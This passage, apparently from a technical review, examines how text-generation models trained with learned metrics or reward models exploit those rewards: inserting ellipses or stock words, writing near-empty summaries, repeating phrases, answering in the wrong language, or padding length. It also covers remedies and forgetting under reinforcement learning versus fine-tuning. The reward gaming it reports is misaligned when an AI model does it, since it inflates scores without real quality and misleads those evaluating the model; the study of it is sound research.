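Limited exploration keeps a policy from finding better text, but it also offers some protection against this loop because the policy finds fewer of the outputs that the metric overrates.

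### Three sources of error in a learned reward

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) distinguished three ways a learned metric can come to overrate bad text. Annotators may have made systematic mistakes when labelling the metric's training data. The labels may be right, but an irrelevant or incomplete feature happens to correlate with high ratings in the data. Or the data may lack a whole kind of text, which they call covariate shift.

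They demonstrated each cause with Sudoku, because a program can check whether a completed grid is valid. The policy received the first 36 to 80 of a grid's 81 numbers and wrote the rest. The reward was a small neural network's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid.

| Flaw in the reward's training data | Reward's test accuracy | Valid grids during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
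| Wrong labels on 0.05% of examples | 99.3% | under 15% |
| One feature almost separates valid from invalid grids | 99.9% | about 7% (first 1,500 steps) |
| All examples end in 1 | 96.5% | under 10% |

In the experiment on labelling errors, 500 of the million grids in the data were invalid but labelled valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The reward network accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7. During training, the policy's average reward rose above 0.8, and about 85% of its grids ended in 7. A policy that had only next-token training on the grids labelled valid, including the 500 wrong ones, completed 74.7% of grids correctly. The bad labels therefore did far more damage through the reward than through next-token training.

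In the second experiment, all the labels were correct. But 99.9% of the invalid grids repeated a number in the last row, so the reward network could classify grids almost perfectly from that row alone. The policy learned to avoid repeats there and broke the other rules. Of its grids without such a repeat, 92.8% were invalid, yet these invalid grids had an average reward of 0.983.

In the covariate shift experiment, every grid in the reward network's training data ended in 1. The network wrongly accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other numbers. A test set drawn from the same data could not have revealed this, because it would contain no grids ending in other numbers.

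### What the policies learned to write

Pang and colleagues saw similar failures in real tasks. They trained a network on expert annotations of errors in Chinese-to-English translations to score each token by how likely it was to be correct. The experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") in the data as correct. When the researchers trained a translation model on these scores, the share of its translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters. BLEU was 23.1 before this training and never exceeded 21.0 afterwards. The reward for a translation was the sum of its token scores, so inserting extra high-scoring tokens may have been an especially effective way to increase it.

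In another run the policy overused "conduct", a word that makes up only 0.01% of the tokens in the data and that the experts had nearly always marked as correct. In one translation, 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence", whereas in the reference they reported it. In a third run the policy overused "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspected that if they banned such expressions, the policy would overuse others that were harder to spot.

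Two further experiments involved text that was missing from the metric's data. One rewarded summaries for being faithful to a set of news articles. The shortest summary in the rated data had seven tokens, but after training, more than 90% of the policy's summaries had at most two and so contained almost nothing that could be false.

The other experiment used BLEURT to train a German-to-English translation model. The model's BLEURT score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but its translations of source sentences longer than 180 tokens became more and more repetitive, with runs of phrases such as "and then, you know". BLEURT did not penalize the repetition. Long translations in which over 40% of the three-word sequences were repeats had an average BLEURT score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for those with under 20%. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's rated data were that repetitive.

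The researchers tested only one remedy, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and even a strong penalty did not remove the repetition. They reviewed other remedies without testing them, including new human ratings of the policy's latest outputs and a second network that detects machine-written text. In the Sudoku experiments, they chose the penalty strength that gave the highest reward, to make the failure visible. The experiments therefore show that an accurate metric can fail badly as a reward, but not how often this happens in practice.

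### Training translation models on BLEURT

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, got better results from an earlier version of BLEURT. They hoped it would distinguish between phrases that do not match the reference, all of which BLEU treats alike. Their method generates ten translations of each source sentence with beam search rather than random sampling, and uses BLEURT to pick the best and the worst. Training then raises the model's score for the best until it exceeds its score for the worst by a set margin.

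| Translation into English from | BLEU before | BLEU after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

The paper describes the gain for Japanese as 31%, but a percentage means little here because the zero point of BLEURT scores is arbitrary. The gain was 0.048, a tenth of the standard deviation of scores for individual translations by the starting models (0.48).

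BLEU for Japanese fell by eight points, but a drop in BLEU does not prove reward hacking, because a policy that learns to paraphrase will match the reference less often even where it gets the meaning right. Reward hacking means the reward rises while quality does not, so showing it requires separate evidence about quality. In the experiment with the ellipses, the damage was obvious from reading the translations.

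Shu and colleagues looked for such evidence by asking workers on Mechanical Turk to compare translations for adequacy (whether the meaning is right), fluency, and coverage (whether anything is missing). Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The table combines the results for German, Russian and Japanese. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Compared with the starting model | Adequacy, better / worse | Fluency, better / worse | Coverage, better / worse |
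|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on BLEURT | 24% / 22% | 21% / 21% | 23% / 17% |
| Trained on BLEU | 26% / 16% | 21% / 17% | 22% / 16% |

Coverage was the only criterion on which the BLEURT-trained model beat the starting model in all three languages, and the paper calls this a clear sign of improvement. Results for adequacy varied by language, and fluency did not improve overall. But the coverage margin of 23% to 17% is about 35 wins to 25 losses in at most 150 comparisons, which could easily arise by chance. The BLEU-trained model did at least as well against the starting model, although workers chose the BLEURT-trained model slightly more often when they compared the two directly.

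For Japanese, workers found the BLEURT-trained model's translations more adequate in 26% of cases and less adequate in 29%. BLEU therefore fell eight points without a large loss of quality, and BLEURT rose without a gain. Most workers compared the translations with the reference, and any resulting bias would favour translations that share its wording.

The researchers also read 40 translations whose BLEURT scores had risen sharply while their BLEU scores had fallen. They judged 25 to be better than the starting model's, 10 about the same and 5 worse. Most of the improvements were in word choice. They also noticed that BLEURT was unreliable with rare names, since changing only a surname could shift the score considerably.

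These results are compatible with those of Pang and colleagues. Both studies used BLEURT, but the repetition Pang and colleagues found was in very long sentences, while Shu and colleagues tested on texts averaging about 26 words per sentence. Shu and colleagues' method also chose among the ten translations that beam search found, which gives a policy less opportunity to discover strange outputs than random sampling does.

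### COMET and MetricX as rewards for large language models

Recent work applies GRPO to translation with newer metrics as rewards. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), for example, uses COMET and COMETKiwi. Quality estimation metrics need no reference translations, so a model can train on any text in the source language, but the lack of a reference also leaves them with less information for detecting bad outputs.

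Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, gave examples of errors that MetricX overlooks. Its scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. They asked for a Chinese translation of an English sentence about gymnastics and scored several faulty outputs. A translation into Korean scored −2.36, an English rewording of the source −3.08, and a Chinese translation written out twice −2.91. The highest score, −2.05, was for a translation with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry about safety. When they used such metrics as rewards, models learned to repeat the source sentence in some language pairs.

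The researchers added checks to the reward to address these failures. One program identifies the language of each output, and any output in the wrong language gets −25. Another matches words in the output with words in the source and combines precision and recall into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers multiply this score by 20 and add it to the MetricX score. If an output translates all ten words of a source sentence and adds ten unrelated ones, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and the combined score is 0.67, so the extra words reduce the reward by 6.7 points. Words copied from the source match perfectly, so the researchers added another program to hide passages in the wrong language before the matching.

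The researchers used this reward to train LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on 1,414 combinations of source and target language. For comparison, they had the same model write 32 translations of each sentence and used the one with the highest reward for ordinary training. In the table, spBLEU is BLEU computed on pieces of words, and xCOMET is a newer version of COMET. In the xCOMET and MetricX columns, outputs in the wrong language get the lowest possible score.

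| Training | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.27 | 64.97 | −7.42 |
| Ordinary training on the best of 32 | 18.82 | 67.27 | −6.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 19.49 | 71.34 | −5.40 |

Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model used as a judge, also gave the trained model a higher average score, 67.03 versus 57.25. This score and the gain in spBLEU are good evidence that the translations improved. Part of the improvement probably comes from the model writing in the right language more often, which both the reward and the evaluation take into account.

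Some of the gain may still be specific to learned metrics. Ordinary training achieved 70% of reinforcement learning's gain on spBLEU, but only about 36% of its gain on xCOMET and MetricX. This could mean that reinforcement learning conveyed meaning better in ways spBLEU misses, or that it learned to produce text that these two metrics overrate.

### PrefBERT and a reward model that favoured length

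Li, Chang and colleagues compared PrefBERT with three other rewards for training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer open-ended questions. One was GRM-Llama-3B, a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers and about twenty times the size of PrefBERT. GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. Four co-authors also rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them.

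| Reward | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

With GRM-Llama-3B as the reward, the policy was writing up to the 1,024-token limit by step 60. GPT-4 rated its answers as highly as those from the PrefBERT run, but people disliked them for being wordy. A reward model and an independent judge can evidently both favour long answers, in which case the judge's scores will not show the problem.

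People preferred the PrefBERT-trained model to the others of its size, but it is unclear by how much. The paper gives the model's overall human rating as 3.36 but lists higher ratings for each of the three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The model used structured formatting in 81% of its answers, up from 29% before training, and the raters often found such answers easier to read. The added formatting may be a real improvement, or PrefBERT may overrate it and the raters happened to like it too.

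### Reward models and metrics as one kind of object

The reward model GRM-Llama-3B and the metric BLEURT are both networks that take a text and predict how people would judge it. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that the reward-model and metric research communities are studying the same thing under different names and repeating each other's mistakes. He analysed citations in up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, and found that fewer than 10% of the cited papers came from the other field.

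To show what reward-model researchers might be missing, he compared COMETKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, with two much larger language models on a set of difficult translation pairs from one of the researchers' benchmarks. The task is to pick the translation in each pair that people rated higher.

| Translation | COMETKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
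| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |

The old metric was competitive for translations into German or Chinese, but much worse than GPT-4o for translations into English. In a second test, on whether an article supports its summary, a specialized metric's scores correlated with human judgments at 0.59, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for general language models. The specialized metric had an advantage because it had been trained on data from the same benchmark. The two tests support using existing metrics as a point of comparison, but they do not show that metrics are better in general.

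Gehrmann does not want research on metrics and research on reward models to merge. Metrics usually measure one defined quality, while a reward model has to cover many tasks and may reflect a company's policies, such as which requests to refuse. He also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If everyone trained and evaluated on the same few models, nothing would be left to detect the errors those models share.

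The differences between a reward's scores also have to be the right size, because they can affect training even when the outputs are ranked correctly. Gehrmann notes that reward-model benchmarks usually report only how often the model picks the best output, which gives little evidence of whether the differences are the right size.

### Evaluating with a different metric

The simplest safeguard is to measure quality with something other than the reward. This worked in the experiment with the ellipses, where BLEU fell while the learned reward rose. But the second measure has to have different flaws from the reward. GPT-4 could not reveal a bias towards length that it shared with the reward model. xCOMET would be a poor check on a policy trained on MetricX alone, because it also rated the Korean translation highly, at 97.90 out of 100.

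In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), the organizers of the WMT contests released a provisional ranking based on automatic metrics and warned that it might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations. Like best-of-N sampling with ROUGE, this can exploit a metric's errors without any reinforcement learning. The warning does not include an estimate of how large the bias is. The organizers said that a ranking based on human evaluation would replace the provisional one.

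### Refitting the metric on new outputs

Another safeguard is to pause training periodically, collect the policy's latest outputs and refit the metric on them. This addresses covariate shift directly, since the metric then learns from the kind of text the policy now writes. New human ratings are the best data for this but are expensive, particularly for translation, where raters must know both languages.

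In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) fitted a reward model to distinguish between two sets of English translations of Chinese video subtitles. They treated GPT-4o's translations as good and those of their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, as weak. The reward model told them apart with 99.5% accuracy. When they used it as the reward for GRPO, the reward rose steadily, but the policy began to output translations of sentences that were not in the source. By GPT-4o's ratings, the gap between the policy's translations and GPT-4o's own narrowed at first and then widened.

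The researchers then refitted the reward model on the policy's new translations, along with some from earlier rounds, and continued training. They did this twice.

| Training | Accuracy as rated by GPT-4o | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.52 | 64.03 |
| Ordinary training on GPT-4o's translations | 2.97 | 65.89 |
| Original reward model | 2.69 | 65.22 |
| After one refit | 3.28 | 66.27 |
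| After two refits | 3.06 | 66.49 |

The policy performed worse than ordinary training before the first refit and better after it. After the second refit, GPT-4o's rating fell while the COMETKiwi score rose slightly, so it is unclear whether the translations got better or worse. GPT-4o is not an independent judge, because it wrote the translations that the reward model treats as good.

This kind of refitting is limited because it trains the reward model to recognize which system wrote a translation, and always treats GPT-4o's as the better one. If the policy began to write better translations than GPT-4o, the next refit would train the reward model to score them lower, unless the researchers' filter removed them for being too similar to GPT-4o's. Human ratings would avoid this problem.

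### Combining several metrics in an ensemble

An ensemble scores each output with several metrics and combines the scores, for example by taking their average or minimum. This helps if the metrics overrate different texts, because a policy then has to find outputs that all of them overrate. It helps much less if their errors overlap. The Korean translation would still get a high reward from an ensemble of MetricX and xCOMET with either rule.

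In Gehrmann's test on summaries, the language models matched the human yes-or-no answers in only 70% to 74% of cases. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave the same answer as each other 89% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on only about 60% of the summaries. Most of their mistakes must therefore have been shared, so combining the two models would correct few of them.

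He also points to MetaMetrics, a method that combines existing metrics and has done well on both a WMT metrics contest and a reward-model benchmark. Those tests used finished texts, so they do not show whether a combination remains reliable when a policy trains against it. Liu and colleagues' reward is more relevant evidence. Its language-identification program is much simpler than MetricX, but it catches an error that MetricX misses and that a second metric of the same kind might also miss.

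## What a model loses when it is trained on a score alone

Even an accurate metric may measure only some of the starting model's abilities. Training on its score can damage the others, and researchers call several kinds of this damage "forgetting".

A policy can lose fluency on the task it is trained on, as in the ROUGE-only model's summaries that stopped in mid-sentence. It can also lose variety and write nearly the same text each time, even if that text is good. And it can get worse at other tasks. For example, training on headlines might make it worse at arithmetic.

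Each loss needs a separate test. Human ratings are the most direct measure of fluency. A simpler substitute is Distinct-1, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. "The state of the state of the state" has three different words out of eight, so it scores 0.38. Distinct-1 detects repetition but not bad grammar. Self-BLEU measures variety by comparing each output with the policy's other outputs as if they were reference texts, so a high score means the outputs are alike. To test other abilities, researchers run unrelated benchmarks before and after training and report the drop in accuracy.

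### Why the highest-scoring policy writes one text

Expected reward is the average of the rewards, weighted by how often the policy writes each text. In the earlier example, the policy has three possible translations, which score 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. Moving one percentage point of probability from the second translation to the first adds 0.007 to the expected reward. The gain is the same whether the first translation already has a probability of 0.2 or 0.9. Because this gain never shrinks, the expected reward is highest when the policy writes the first translation every time.

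Next-token training and reward maximization have different optima. If 60% of translators would write "two men" and 40% would write "a pair of men", the next-token loss is lowest when the policy gives the two phrases probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. But if the reward is 1 for matching a randomly chosen translator and 0 otherwise, a policy that keeps those proportions gets an average reward of 0.52, while one that always writes "two men" gets 0.60. Maximizing the reward therefore removes variety that the policy learned from next-token training.

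The starting model does not appear in the expected reward either. It supplies the first samples, and after that only the scores matter. In the earlier ROUGE-L example, an unfinished headline outscores a finished one, so a policy choosing between them gets the highest expected reward by always writing the unfinished one. The reference would score higher than both, but the policy has no reference for a new article, so it learns wording that tends to match references.

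The objective also doesn't include prompts from other tasks, so it neither rewards nor penalizes the loss of other abilities. Whether the model keeps them depends on how much the updates disturb parameters that several tasks share.

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, many texts can tie for the highest score, and any mixture of them is equally good, but training can still reduce variety. Suppose two headlines earn 1 and start with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, while a third output, with the remaining 0.7, earns 0. If each output has its own raw score (logit), REINFORCE changes that score on average in proportion to the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The likelier headline's raw score therefore rises twice as fast at first. If the steps are small, the odds between the two headlines start at 2 to 1, reach about 5 to 1 when the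 third output's probability has fallen to 10%, and reach about 14 to 1 when it has fallen to 1%.

### What usually stops training before it collapses

Models in published runs rarely come close to writing a single text, partly because the runs are short. Researchers often make only one or a few passes through the data, or stop when the score on a development set stops improving. The translation system that Choshen and colleagues trained on BLEU, for example, kept most of its entropy.

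Limited exploration also slows the collapse, because a policy cannot shift probability toward the highest-scoring text if it never samples that text. With GRPO, the updates from the reward also stop once all the outputs for a prompt are identical, because their advantages are then zero, but by then most of the variety is gone.

These brakes work less well when a reward is easy to earn and training is long.

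### Reward maximization with GPT-2

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, measured the effects of training on a score alone. They used the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model, which has 117 million parameters, to generate texts of 40 tokens without a prompt. In six tasks, a text earned a reward of 1 if it met a condition and 0 otherwise. Depending on the task, the text had to contain a given word, contain a word from a list, or have a sentiment that a classifier recognized. Each run lasted 4,500 rounds of 512 texts, or about 2.3 million texts.

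The researchers measured distance from the starting model by KL divergence. This is the average of log(p/q) over texts the trained policy writes, where p is a text's probability under the policy and q is its probability under the starting model. It is zero if the two models are identical.

The table shows the results for REINFORCE with no restraint. The starting model's Distinct-1 was 0.86 in every task, and its Self-BLEU was between 0.80 and 0.82. The column "Smallest KL needed" gives the distance to the closest possible model that always meets the condition.

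| Condition | Texts meeting it, before and after | Smallest KL needed | KL after training | Distinct-1 after | Self-BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "amazing" | 0% to 100% | 6.0 | 78.4 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Contains "WikiLeaks" | 0% to 100% | 8.5 | 117.2 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Science word | 6% to 100% | 2.8 | 66.7 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Politics word | 7% to 100% | 2.7 | 65.1 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Positive sentiment | 17% to 100% | 2.1 | 80.1 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
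| Negative sentiment | 13% to 100% | 2.1 | 70.4 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

REINFORCE met every condition, but it moved the policy between 13 and 38 times as far as necessary. A distance of 80 over 40 tokens means the policy typically gave each token it wrote about seven times the probability that the starting model gave it.

The sample texts show both kinds of damage. The policy trained to include "WikiLeaks" wrote texts that opened with a few words about politics and then repeated "committee chair" until they reached the length limit. One of these texts appeared 570 times in 10,000 samples. In the politics task, the policy kept repeating "the state of the state of".

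Fluency and variety did not always decline together. Under the negative-sentiment reward, Distinct-1 stayed close to its starting value while Self-BLEU rose by 0.11. Individual texts were therefore not very repetitive, but they resembled one another more. Methods that also limited the distance from the starting model kept the KL divergence below 8 in all six tasks, but most of them met the conditions less often.

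Korbak and colleagues describe the damage as catastrophic forgetting, but they tested only the kinds of text the models were trained to write, so their results do not show whether the models also got worse at unrelated tasks.

### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Two later studies did test unrelated tasks, and both found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the next token in example answers.

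In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. For supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and chemistry, they used correct answers written by DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks in areas such as general knowledge, common sense and programming.

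A single setting could make either method look bad, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different learning rates and other settings. For each method, they compared the models that best combined new and old abilities. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old tasks stayed almost unchanged with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in mathematics.

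In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) used four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were following precise instructions (IFEval), answering general knowledge questions (MMLU), and solving Countdown puzzles, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A larger Llama model wrote the answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. The table shows the gain on the new task, then the average drop on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

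| Model and new task | Supervised fine-tuning | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
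| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Models trained with GRPO lost at most 3.4 points here, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost between 5.6 and 38.5. The GRPO runs in the table included a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models were trained on IFEval.

In one extreme case, fine-tuning the Llama model on Countdown answers reduced its win rate against GPT-4 on a test of ordinary conversation from 41.6% to 0.0%. After GRPO on the same puzzles, the win rate was 42.0%. The zero suggests that the fine-tuned model had stopped giving normal answers at all, rather than forgotten particular facts.

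### Learning from the model's own samples

Both studies attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning outputs that the policy itself has just written. Supervised fine-tuning raises a token's raw score most when the model gives that token a low probability. If the next token in an example answer has a probability of 0.001, fine-tuning raises its raw score by 0.999, before scaling by the learning rate. REINFORCE with a reward of 1 would make the same change only when the policy sampled that token, which happens on average once in a thousand tries. This limited exploration therefore also protects the policy's existing behavior. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) gives a similar explanation for robot-control models, which forgot much more when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning.

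Training a model on another model's answers can make it forget what it learned before, even when all the answers are correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier that learns both the right category and the particular wording of its examples. Fitting the wording can shift the boundary between categories and undo earlier learning. The proof covers only single-token outputs from a linear model.

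Shenfeld and colleagues tested the explanation by comparing four training methods on the chemistry questions. Two trained on the model's own samples and two on outside answers, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Training on the model's own samples preserved old abilities better and changed the model less, while learning from wrong answers made little difference.

The samples have to be recent to limit forgetting. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correct answers that the starting model had written before training, and forgetting was severe, with a drop of 34.6 points for Llama 3.2 1B trained on MMLU. Forgetting was mild or absent when they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

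That result fits poorly with a theoretical argument in *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers gives the closest distribution to that model, by KL divergence, among all those that are always correct. The starting model's own correct answers are a sample from this distribution, yet the Llama model trained on them ended at a distance of 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. Evidently, training on a finite sample with a particular learning rate need not produce the distribution the sample came from.

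They also prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest policy that always succeeds, but only under strong assumptions, including nearly exact optimization at each step, which they acknowledge neural networks do not generally satisfy. In the example with two tied headlines, the closest such policy would keep the odds at 2 to 1, while small gradient steps raise them past 14 to 1. Korbak and colleagues' runs also ended far from the closest solution, even though their REINFORCE policies learned only from their own samples and the reward was 1 or 0.

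### Does distance predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues claim that forgetting can be predicted, whatever the training method, from the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model on prompts from the new task. They average over the starting model's outputs, so the divergence is large when the trained model rarely produces texts that the starting model used to write. Korbak and colleagues averaged over the trained model's outputs instead.

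Their clearest evidence comes from a small network that first learned to label both digits and items of clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve fitted to the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the parameters had moved. Supervised training on labels chosen to keep the KL divergence as small as possible caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. For the language models, the fitted curve explained 71% of the variation.

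Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, which means that KL divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues measured how close the points were to a straight line, while the other study fitted a curve.

The correlation also pools 18 combinations of two small models, three training methods and three tasks, and distances differ greatly between tasks. GRPO moved the small Llama model a distance of 70.6 on Countdown without any forgetting, while fine-tuning the small Qwen model on its own MMLU answers moved it only 3.0 and caused 14.0 points of forgetting. Computed separately for each task, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown.

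Each of those higher figures is based on only six points and comes largely from the gap between GRPO and the two kinds of fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on the model's own answers with fine-tuning on another model's, and in four of six cases the method with the larger KL divergence had the smaller drop. In these data, KL divergence therefore separates reinforcement learning from fine-tuning well, but it does not reliably predict which kind of fine-tuning will do more damage.

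*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that KL divergence does not fully predict forgetting. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on science questions, the paper found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal components behind earlier abilities, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

### A challenge to the 2025 findings

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) argues that much of the forgetting blamed on supervised fine-tuning comes from poor training settings. Researchers usually choose the learning rate and batch size that score best on the new task, but several settings may score almost equally well and still differ greatly in what the model forgets.

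They repeated the experiment in which Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting, which trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO on MMLU and caused essentially no loss on other tasks. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, gentler settings lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on the old ones.

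Chen and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate for fine-tuning on the model's own answers reduced forgetting, but the models did not reach the same accuracy on the new task even with more training. The new result shows that this trade-off does not always occur. It challenges the findings of Shenfeld and colleagues less, because they had already compared many settings for both methods.

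Most of Joshi and colleagues' comparisons involve self-distillation instead of reinforcement learning. In self-distillation, a copy of the model that has the example answer guides the model's own attempt token by token, so the model still learns from its own samples. The researchers chose settings by adding the gain on the new task to the change on old ones. The table shows the gain and the drop for Qwen2.5-7B under these settings for two of the three tasks.

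| New task | Supervised fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

Fine-tuning did about as well as self-distillation on chemistry, but on the bar exam it gained less and caused more forgetting. With the drop on old tasks limited to three points, fine-tuning gained 7.3 points on the bar exam and self-distillation gained 18.5. So learning from the model's own samples still helped on one task after careful tuning, and it also made the results less sensitive to the settings.

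Scores fell most on tests that required the model to write something, such as code or a solution to a mathematics problem. Multiple-choice scores were much steadier. Some apparent forgetting may therefore be a failure to produce a suitable answer rather than a loss of knowledge.

*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also supports training on the model's own samples. While a model learns a new task, the method has it answer some prompts from earlier tasks and trains it on the answers that score well, which reduced forgetting. The paper attributes this to the answers coming from the model itself, not to their quality alone. But quality must matter too, because training on the model's low-scoring answers did worse than ordinary replay of earlier data.

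### Why the findings differ

Korbak and colleagues measured repetition and variety in the texts their policies were trained to write, whereas the later studies measured accuracy on other tasks. Both kinds of result can hold for the same model, because it can answer every benchmark question correctly while using the same wording each time.

The rewards also differed. GPT-2 could earn full reward with any nonsense that contained the right word. A correct chemistry answer is harder to produce without using abilities the model already has, so rewarding it is more likely to preserve them. A model could still lose abilities that the new task does not use, such as refusing harmful requests, but the small drops under GRPO are evidence that this mostly did not happen.

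The studies also used different baselines. Korbak and colleagues compared REINFORCE with the starting model and with methods that stayed close to it, while the later studies compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can do more damage than a method that stays close to the starting model, but less than badly tuned supervised fine-tuning.

None of these studies used BLEU, ROUGE or a learned metric as the reward. Nonsense is less likely to score well on such metrics than on a reward that only checks for one word, but training on them may reduce the variety of a model's output more than rewarding correct answers does. All correct answers earn the same reward, whereas a metric usually scores one wording higher than another with the same meaning. Chang and colleagues did train models on BLEU, but their benchmarks tested instruction following, the skill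 the models were trained on, so the results cannot show whether the training damaged unrelated abilities.

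## Keeping the trained model close to the starting model

An objective based only on expected reward doesn't encourage a policy to retain what it learned before, so researchers often add another term. This can be the next-token loss, which moves the policy towards the reference texts, or a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, which keeps the policy closer to that model.

### Mixing in the next-token loss

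Paulus and colleagues trained their news summarizer on a weighted sum of two losses:

L = γ × L(reward) + (1 − γ) × L(next token)

"A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization" trains a summarizer on a weighted sum of two losses, with a weight of γ = 0.9984 on the ROUGE loss and 1 − γ on the ordinary next-token loss. The paper keeps the next-token loss on the grounds that it teaches the model which words naturally follow which, something ROUGE does not measure. Raters found the resulting summaries far more readable than those from a model trained on ROUGE alone.

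The remaining weight of 0.0016 on the next-token loss is not negligible, because the two losses differ in scale. If a sampled summary scores 0.05 above the greedy summary that serves as the baseline, the reward loss pushes up its log-probability with a weight of about 0.05, roughly 31 times the weight on the reference summary. But some samples score below the baseline, so many of those pushes cancel, while the next-token loss always pushes towards the reference summary.

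The mixed loss does not include the starting model's probabilities. This hardly mattered for the 2017 summarizer, which had already been trained on the same reference summaries. But if a large language model already writes better than the references, the next-token loss makes it worse. Training on outside texts can also cause forgetting. Because the mixed loss needs a reference text, it does not suit training on source sentences alone with a quality estimation metric.

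### Melodies and molecules

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, tied the policy to the starting model itself. Their networks generated musical notes and chemical symbols instead of words, but they also worked one token at a time. Training maximized

(average reward) / c − KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence here is averaged over the policy's own outputs, and a larger c gives the reward less influence.

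For the music task, the starting model was trained on melodies from 30,000 songs and often repeated the same note too many times. The researchers wrote a reward based on rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and repeating short motifs. The reward subtracted 100 points for excessive repetition of a note. They trained with versions of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible next token. The table shows the version called Ψ-learning, with c set to 0.5.

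| Measure | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
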